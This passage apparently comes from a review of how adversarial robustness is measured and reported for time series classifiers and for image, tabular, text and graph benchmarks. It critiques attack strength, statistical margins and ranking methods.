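Kroll compared three self-supervised networks, which learn to summarise series without labels. TS2Vec learns to summarise the same moment similarly in two differently cropped and masked copies of a series. TS-TCC predicts later parts of one altered copy from another, and Series2Vec learns how similar pairs of series are. A support vector machine (SVM), a separate classifier trained on the summaries, then assigns the label.

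Two of the attacks did not use the target network's gradients. For the transferred attack, Kroll trained substitute networks on a separate 15% of each training set and ran PGD on those. The other attack evolved one change for a whole dataset by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the ones that altered the most labels. The average relative drops in accuracy, in percent, were:

| Attack | TS2Vec | TS-TCC | Series2Vec |
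|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.4 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| BIM | 7.4 | 8.6 | 21.3 |
| PGD | 7.3 | 20.1 | 27.7 |
| Transferred PGD, best of three substitutes | 8.0 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| One shared change | 6.9 | 10.6 | 29.1 |

In the thesis, Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust of the three networks and credits its training method. Kroll also writes that attack strength follows the order FGSM, BIM, PGD for all three, but the results in the table don't follow that order for TS2Vec and TS-TCC.

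The pattern suggests the white-box attacks were too weak. On TS2Vec, PGD did no more damage than a single FGSM step and less than an attack transferred from TS-TCC. The substitutes had very little data, since 15% of a training set of 50 is only seven or eight series. On Series2Vec, one change shared by every series in a dataset did more damage than PGD, which could tailor its change to each series. On TS-TCC, PGD did more than twice as much damage as BIM, although they differ mainly in PGD's random start. Kroll suspects gradient masking in TS-TCC, but the TS2Vec results give similar reason to suspect it there.

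The SVM is a possible cause, because it comes between the network's summary and the label. Kroll describes the attacks as using the gradient of a loss but doesn't specify how that gradient passes through the SVM. If the attacks used the loss of a different output layer, or the self-supervised training loss, they may have changed the series in ways that had little effect on the SVM's prediction.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adding an ordinary output layer to each network and attacking the network and layer together. Their FFT attack on TS2V succeeded 65% of the time, with a mean ℓ2 size of 0.855 for the successful changes. Kroll's limit of 0.1 per point allows an ℓ2 size of 0.98 even on ECG200, whose series have only 96 points. Larger changes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two results, though Li and colleagues' changes may have exceeded 0.1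 at individual points. The robustness that the thesis reports for TS2Vec is best treated as unproven.

TS2Vec's resistance also varied by dataset. Under PGD, its accuracy stayed at 95% on ItalyPowerDemand but fell from 75% to 43% on ChlorineConcentration. The attacks evidently worked to some degree on ChlorineConcentration, and a test with random noise of the same size would have shown how much the gradients contributed to the drop.

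The thesis offers some evidence that accuracy and robustness rank classifiers differently. Dividing the absolute drops by the relative ones gives average clean accuracies of roughly 76% for TS2Vec, 74% for Series2Vec and 67% for TS-TCC. These figures are approximate because an average of ratios need not equal the ratio of averages. Subtracting the absolute drops under PGD leaves about 70% for TS2Vec and 54% for each of the other two. Series2Vec's lead of about seven points over TS-TCC therefore disappears under attack, though better attacks could change this result too.

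### Smaller comparisons

*GENADA* shows how completely the choice of attack can reverse a ranking. These are the shares of predictions changed on GunPoint and PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, where iGENADA is a trained network that alters a series in several passes:

| Dataset and attack | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint, FGSM | 0.533 | 0.876 | 0.064 |
| GunPoint, BIM with 10 steps | 0.820 | 0.969 | 0.989 |
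| PowerCons, BIM with 10 steps | 0.113 | 0.674 | 0.887 |
| PowerCons, iGENADA | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.744 |

On GunPoint, the convolutional network ResCNN looks by far the most robust under FGSM and the least robust under BIM. On PowerCons, the recurrent LSTM looks very robust under BIM, but iGENADA changes two thirds of its predictions.

Ranking the networks by the most successful of the four attacks on each gives a more consistent order. ResCNN is the most fragile on all three datasets, while LSTM is the most robust on two and ties with PatchTST for most robust on PowerCons. But the budget of 0.3 to 0.4 is three to four times Kroll's, and on GunPoint and Strawberry the most successful attack changes between 82% and 99% of predictions for every network. A smaller budget would separate the networks better. The main results table also lists no clean accuracies to compare with this order.

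Galib and Bashyal report both scores. Their classifiers judge from brain activity whether a person's eyes are open or closed. The last column below is the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| LSTM with several layers | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| GRU | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| CNN | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.54 |
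| Simple recurrent network | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The simple recurrent network is the least accurate on clean data but ties for first place under attack. The comparison under attack is unfair, however, because Galib and Bashyal tuned the attack budget separately for each model, between 0.1 and 0.3. A network tested at 0.1 would naturally keep more accuracy than one tested at 0.3, so the tie is not good evidence that the two scores conflict.

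Their attacks were also weak. FGSM did more damage than BIM on all seven networks, and Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is the stronger attack. More likely, BIM used too few steps or unsuitable step sizes. All the data came from one continuous 117-second recording, so the results are weak evidence about other people or even other sessions.

Kocal and colleagues compared the most networks, 14, but published averages for the best, worst and randomly chosen ones instead of ranking them all. On clean data, the best network for each dataset averaged 95.0% accuracy, a random choice 81.0% and the worst 44.4%. When a single attack altered all the data, the lowest attack success rate on each dataset averaged about 18 percentage points below that of a random choice. The choice of network therefore seems to matter for both accuracy and robustness, but the averages don't show whether the same networks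 did well on both.

The lowest accuracy suggests that some networks had barely learned the task. These networks may have a low attack success rate because they assign nearly every series to the same class.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with a perfect attack, robust accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test series. If a classifier withstands attack on a share p of n independent test series, the 95% margin of error is approximately

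1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 0.5:

| Test series | Margin at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 28 (Coffee) | ±18.5 points |
| 40 (BasicMotions) | ±15.5 points |
| 100 (ECG200) | ±9.8 points |
| 320 (UWaveGestureLibrary) | ±5.5 points |
| 3,840 (ChlorineConcentration) | ±1.6 points |

Robust accuracy is often less certain than clean accuracy on the same test set. With 100 series, the margin of error is about 4 points for a clean accuracy of 95% and about 10 points for a robust accuracy of 50%. A test set large enough to show which of two classifiers is more accurate may therefore be too small to show which is more robust.

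The formula treats each score separately, but testing two classifiers on the same series allows a more precise comparison. Suppose one is robust on 60 of 100 series and the other on 50. If the first is robust on every series where the second is, they differ on only ten series, all in favour of the first. Equally robust classifiers would produce a result this lopsided about once in 500 comparisons. If instead only the first is robust on 30 series and only the second on 20, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Publishing the result for each series would let readers make this comparison.

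Choosing the best of many classifiers introduces another error. If 14 networks each had a true attack success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the lowest rate measured on the 40 series in BasicMotions would be about 13 points below the average by luck alone. The effect is smaller in practice because networks tend to fail on the same series and most of Kocal and colleagues' datasets have larger test sets. Some of their 18-point advantage for the best network is still probably luck.

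Retraining a network from a different random start can also change its score. If its robust accuracy on one dataset has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, two equally robust networks, each trained once, could easily differ by up to 14 points. Averaging five runs of each would reduce this to about 6 points. Kroll trained each network once. This matters more for results on single datasets than for averages over 128 datasets, where such variation largely cancels.

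None of these margins allows for a weak attack, and extra test series or training runs don't correct the error it causes.

### Averages and ranks across datasets

Combining results from many datasets requires a decision about how much each should count. Suppose two classifiers have these robust accuracies:

| | Dataset 1 (1,000 series) | Dataset 2 (1,000 series) | Dataset 3 (30 series) | Mean of datasets | Share of all series | Average rank |
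|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 20% | 46.7% | 59.4% | 1.33 |
| Q | 55% | 55% | 50% | 53.3% | 54.9% | 1.67 |

Q has the higher mean across datasets, but P scores higher when every series counts equally and has the better average rank. The mean gives the 30 series in the third dataset as much weight as the 1,000 in each of the others. Average ranks also weight the datasets equally, but they don't reflect that P trails by 30 points on the third dataset and leads by only 5 on the others.

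Kroll used ranks with two tests that are common in comparisons on the archive. The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. For k methods on N datasets, with Rⱼ as the average rank of method j, its statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · (Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

If this is large enough, the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

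CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q comes from a table and grows slowly with k. At the usual 5% level, studies of these sizes would have the following critical differences:

| Study | Methods (k) | Datasets (N) | Critical difference | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 128 | 0.54 | 4 |
| Kroll, all pairs of network and attack | 21 | 128 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Kocal and colleagues | 14 | 6 | 8.1 | 13 |
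| *GENADA* | 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 2 |

With three networks and three datasets, two networks can differ significantly only if one ranks first and the other last on every dataset. The formula for significance is also unreliable with so few datasets. A comparison across the full archive can detect much smaller differences, but the archive's datasets are not all independent. For example, the three pig-identification datasets pose nearly the same problem, but each counts as a separate dataset.

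A method's rank also depends on which other methods are included. Kroll ranked 21 combinations of network and attack together by relative drop, so adding another weak attack on TS2Vec would change the other networks' average ranks. It would be clearer to find the strongest attack on each series first and then rank only the three networks.

A statistically significant result does not show that the attacks were adequate. In Kroll's tests, TS2Vec was significantly more robust, but if the SVM made TS2Vec's gradients useless to the attacks, the measured damage would fall on most of the 128 datasets and the result would be just as significant.

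### Evidence from pretrained forecasting models

Some recent forecasting models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* attacked six of them on eight datasets. These models forecast rather than classify, but the study illustrates the same problem with ranking models by one attack.

Its score is the increase in forecast error under attack divided by the clean error, so 1 means that the error doubled. Besides PGD with 300 steps, the researchers used SimBA, a black-box attack that tries changes in random directions and keeps those that increase the error. Averaged over the eight datasets and several budgets, the scores were:

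| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 |

Under PGD, TimeMoE looks the most robust of the four models tested. But SimBA, which cannot use gradients, did more damage to it than PGD on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input to different parts of the network, which the researchers suggest disrupts the gradient. When each model is scored by its worse result under the two attacks on each dataset, UniTS overtakes TimeMoE. The comparison has no PGD results for Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which convert inputs into discrete values, limiting access to the gradient.

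The study also found a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Giving the models more past values improved their clean forecasts, but when PGD could alter half of those values, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 points increased the error more than sevenfold. Part of that increase may come from the attack being larger, since half of the longer input is 256 points instead of 64. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to gradient attacks, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter version. Model size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

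### What became of the 2019 recommendation

Karim and colleagues addressed their recommendation to the developers of time series classifiers, but the comparisons in this section come mainly from researchers who study attacks and defences and test classifiers that others designed. Middlehurst and colleagues' large comparison, published four years after the recommendation, ranked about forty classifiers without attacking any. In 2022, *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* still urged researchers to consider robustness when evaluating anomaly detectors.

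The robustness studies also use different budgets, norms and scores, as Kroll points out, so readers can seldom compare models across studies. TS2Vec is one of the few models attacked in two studies, and their results give very different impressions of its robustness.

All five comparisons test neural networks, and Kroll's also tests an SVM. None includes ROCKET or HIVE-COTE, the families that lead the accuracy rankings, so the comparisons can't show whether the most accurate classifiers on the archive are also the most robust.

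Kocal and colleagues' system comes closest to what Karim and colleagues recommended. Its database stores accuracy, F1 and attack success rate for each of 588 combinations of network, dataset and attack. A public table of these results would let readers compare all 14 networks on both accuracy and robustness, and exclude those that resist attacks only because they never learned the task.

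## How do benchmarks for images, tables and text report robustness?

The public RobustBench leaderboard lists both accuracy and adversarial robustness for every image classifier it includes. It opened in 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Designers of benchmarks for other data have had to define the allowed changes to an input differently. A norm has no obvious meaning for the words of a sentence, and a small change to one number in a loan application can produce an application that could not exist.

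### A fixed test for every image model

Each RobustBench leaderboard for adversarial robustness uses one dataset and one perturbation budget, ε. CIFAR-10 has one leaderboard with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and another with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Other leaderboards report accuracy under common corruptions, averaged over corruption types and severities.

To enter a model, developers must have a public paper and share the trained model, which the organisers then attack themselves. The rules on gradients, randomness and optimisation loops described earlier also apply. Croce and colleagues admit that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every defence.

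One column gives clean accuracy, another gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a third gives the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted test, which determines the rank. Further columns show whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable and whether the developers used extra training data.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The RobustBench entries also give a history of the record, using the scores that each model has now:

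| Year of publication | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. The leaderboard has no entries published after 2024, so researchers may have beaten the record without submitting their results.

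An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top-ranked network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points lower, but that network is much larger, so the comparison understates how much robust training reduces clean accuracy.

Network size also affects robust accuracy. One team trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracies, from the smallest network to the largest, were 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. A high rank therefore doesn't show that the training method is better. The extra-data column helps only partly, because it doesn't count synthetic images. The top-ranked model was trained with 300 million of them, but this number appears only in a note.

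### Scores that later attacks lowered

AutoAttack flags its own result when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reach. This happened with the k-winners-take-all model. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Four other corrections concern additions to models that were already on a leaderboard. MeanSparse inserts an operation into a trained network, and the Neural ODE entry adds a block of a different kind. The last row comes from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

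| Addition | Original model (%) | With addition, AutoAttack (%) | With addition, stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on the best model of 2023 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE on the best model of 2021 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 model | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

All four additions seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks they were less robust than the original model. The stronger attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, a method from Athalye and colleagues that computes gradients through a smooth substitute. For the Neural ODE, input changes computed on the original model were enough to lower the measured robustness.

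These cases partly answer the objection that developers will tune their models to a standard attack. The second column for robust accuracy lets a correction change the ranking, and this kept MeanSparse out of first place. But AutoAttack did not flag any of the MeanSparse results, so the corrections depended on people designing another attack. People probably do this less often for models in the middle of the table.

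### Is the test too strong, or too narrow?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, objected that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained a simple detector on the strengths of the waves that make up an image, which a Fourier transform calculates. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. Three of the attacks fooled the undefended networks on every image, but they differed greatly in how often they also escaped detection:

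| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

The detector did little better than chance against DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both search for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, which is tiny for an undefended network, while AutoAttack may use the whole perturbation budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and report that AutoAttack remained easier to detect.

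This is good evidence that a simple filter would stop unmodified AutoAttack images, but weak evidence that the leaderboard ranks models badly, because the researchers did not test the robust models it ranks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and researchers had already circumvented ten detection methods by 2017. Robust accuracy is also not meant to measure whether a filter would detect the change.

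Results on the small images in CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger photographs, because AutoAttack became easier to detect at higher resolution. RobustBench has an ImageNet leaderboard, but in 2021 it listed only 6 models for the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 63 for CIFAR-10.

A single budget can also fail to separate models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several qualities, uses FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. A weaker attack spreads the scores out, but some models may then score well only because they mask their gradients. Keeping AutoAttack and lowering ε would avoid this problem. Most time series classifiers have had no adversarial training, so a benchmark that copied a large ε could report near-zero accuracy under attack for most of them.

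A fixed ε also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Croce and colleagues mention a defence that adapts the size of the protected region to each image instead of aiming for one radius. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is 41.44%, but this figure is a poor measure of how well the defence adapts the region.

Croce and colleagues warn that a model with a good score may still be unsafe in real use, since norm-bounded changes and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats. In their 2021 collection, models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources. These models often had higher clean accuracy too, which may partly explain the link.

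In the same collection, most models trained for ℓ∞ robustness were underconfident, a flaw that neither accuracy column shows. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21% for the robust models and 4% for the standard one. Rescaling the confidences narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

### Tables in which the entries must agree

A row in a table describes one case, such as a web address or a loan application, and its entries often constrain one another. For example, a hostname can't be longer than the address that contains it, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. An attack that changes each entry separately can easily produce a row that couldn't describe a real case.

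*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sets rules that altered rows must satisfy in five datasets, which cover phishing addresses, loan applications, malware, hijacked computers and survival in intensive care. Each dataset has between 7 and 360 rules. The benchmark counts an attack as a failure if the altered row breaks a rule, because a monitoring system would presumably reject that row. The attack first follows gradients while penalising broken rules, then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

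The loan data show how little clean accuracy can reveal. Five kinds of neural network had these scores (in %):

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Robust, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
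| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the clean scores differ by at most about 3 points, but the robust scores range from 0.0% to 53.6%. The network with the lowest clean score is by far the most robust. Adversarial training cut STG's robust score on these data by more than 40 points, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved robustness in every case.

TabNet's clean score of 0.0% after adversarial training probably covers only the applications that should be rejected, because the benchmark attacks only that class, the one an attacker wants to escape. If the score covered all applications, the network would have been wrong about every one. If it covers only those that should be rejected, a program that rejected every applicant would score 100% in both columns. Simonetto and colleagues report precision, which would expose such a program, in an appendix.

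On the malware data, the attack rarely succeeded, even against networks with standard training. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. However, the dataset has 24,222 features and each rule involves most of them, so the search may have missed valid changes.

Whether an attack follows the rules also affects which models look best. With ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that followed them. A time series benchmark would have the same problem with physically constrained recordings, as the CERN researchers found when most changes from their naive attack failed the check.

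### Spelling mistakes instead of attacks

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models on 16 main tasks. For as many tasks as possible, they reported accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They argue that measuring all seven on the same tasks keeps the other six from becoming secondary to accuracy.

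The robustness test changes the text in mild ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding common misspellings or changing the capitalisation. The benchmark takes the model's worst result on each question across these versions, then averages those results over all questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly in their original form, but gets two wrong when words are misspelled and two others wrong when the capitalisation changes. Its worst-case score is 60%, although its accuracy on each altered set is 80%.

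Liang and colleagues explain that they did not search for the most damaging text because this would have required many queries adapted to each model, which was not feasible at this scale. The score is therefore stricter than an average over corruptions but much less strict than robust accuracy under attack.

Two of the tasks also use existing sets of film reviews and questions about passages, in which people rewrote the text to change the correct label. These rewrites would expose a model that ignores its input. The spelling test alone might give such a model a high score if it counted unchanged answers. *Dynaboard* (2021), another platform for testing language models, does count unchanged answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 100% on that measure.

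In the 2022 results, accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across all tasks, and text-davinci-002 ranked first on both. But the most accurate model was not always the most robust, and some scores dropped sharply when Liang and colleagues altered the text. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. These models are now old, so the figures are evidence of the value of reporting robustness alongside accuracy, but not of how current systems perform.

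HELM's main leaderboards later stopped reporting robustness alongside accuracy, evidently because the full set of measurements was too demanding to maintain. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the benchmark, called the original design comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". The full evaluation had taken 17.4 million queries and about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) announced a successor that covers only capabilities, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) introduced another leaderboard for general capabilities, with safety on a separate one. The software now has no fixed release schedule, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

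### Graph defences that had not faced a serious attack

Graph neural networks classify items using the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers. An attacker can add or remove links up to a set budget. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that virtually none of the original papers had used an adaptive attack. Most had computed the changes on an undefended network and then applied them to the defended one.

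The researchers selected seven defences, mostly the most cited of each type, before running any experiments, and designed an attack for each. They retuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. At every budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any attack produced, including attacks with smaller budgets. The resulting curve can't rise as the budget grows, which avoids the error in Liu and Luo's results.

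For attacks on all items at once, they summarised the curve by its area above a baseline, the accuracy of a network that ignores the links altogether:

score = area between the robustness curve and the baseline, up to the budget where they meet

Beyond that budget, a user would do better without the graph, so the baseline gives a natural stopping point. The researchers rescale the area so that 0% means no better than the baseline and 100% means perfect accuracy.

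The adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others did about the same. One defence replaces the graph with a simplified version that filters out many altered links. Its accuracy was below 24% after the researchers changed 2% of the links in one of the two main datasets. They took about three days to design a first working attack on this defence, but only half an hour for another.

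Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. They warn that passing it proves little, because the defence that simplifies the graph would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it. The altered time series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published have the same limitation.

Defences with higher clean accuracy also had higher area scores, and Mujkanovic and colleagues report seeing no trade-off. This correlation is partly due to how the score is calculated. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a larger area than a less accurate one if their curves fall at the same rate.

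### Two scores and one ranking

Reporting clean and robust accuracy in separate columns preserves the most information, but the rows still have to be sorted. RobustBench sorts by robust accuracy, so a model could lose 10 points of clean accuracy without falling in the ranking. A reader who cares about both scores has to compare the rows.

A plot makes this easier, with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other. The best candidates are the models on the Pareto frontier, which no other model beats on both scores. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of April 2026, only three of the 99 entries qualify:

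| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 |

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS each combine a robust network with a more accurate one. A plot doesn't show which of the three methods on the frontier is best, and even a tiny lead can put a method there. Adaptive smoothing is on the frontier because its clean accuracy is 0.04 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, although its robust accuracy is 1.65 points lower.

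A weighted average always produces a complete ranking. It uses the earlier formula for expected accuracy, (1 − p) · C + p · R, with a chosen weight in place of p, the share of inputs that an attacker alters. The weight decides between the leader and MixedNUTS:

| Weight on robust accuracy | Leader | MixedNUTS | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7 | 92.6 | MixedNUTS |
| 25% | 88.7 | 88.8 | MixedNUTS |
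| 30% | 87.7 | 87.5 | Leader |
| 50% | 83.7 | 82.5 | Leader |

The order changes at a weight of 27.4%. A user who can estimate p can justify a particular weight, but the designers of a public leaderboard can't know p for every user.

An average can also hide a complete failure. When robust accuracy has a weight of 10%, the ordinarily trained network scores 85.3 and the adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 82.8, even though the attack fools the ordinary network on every image.
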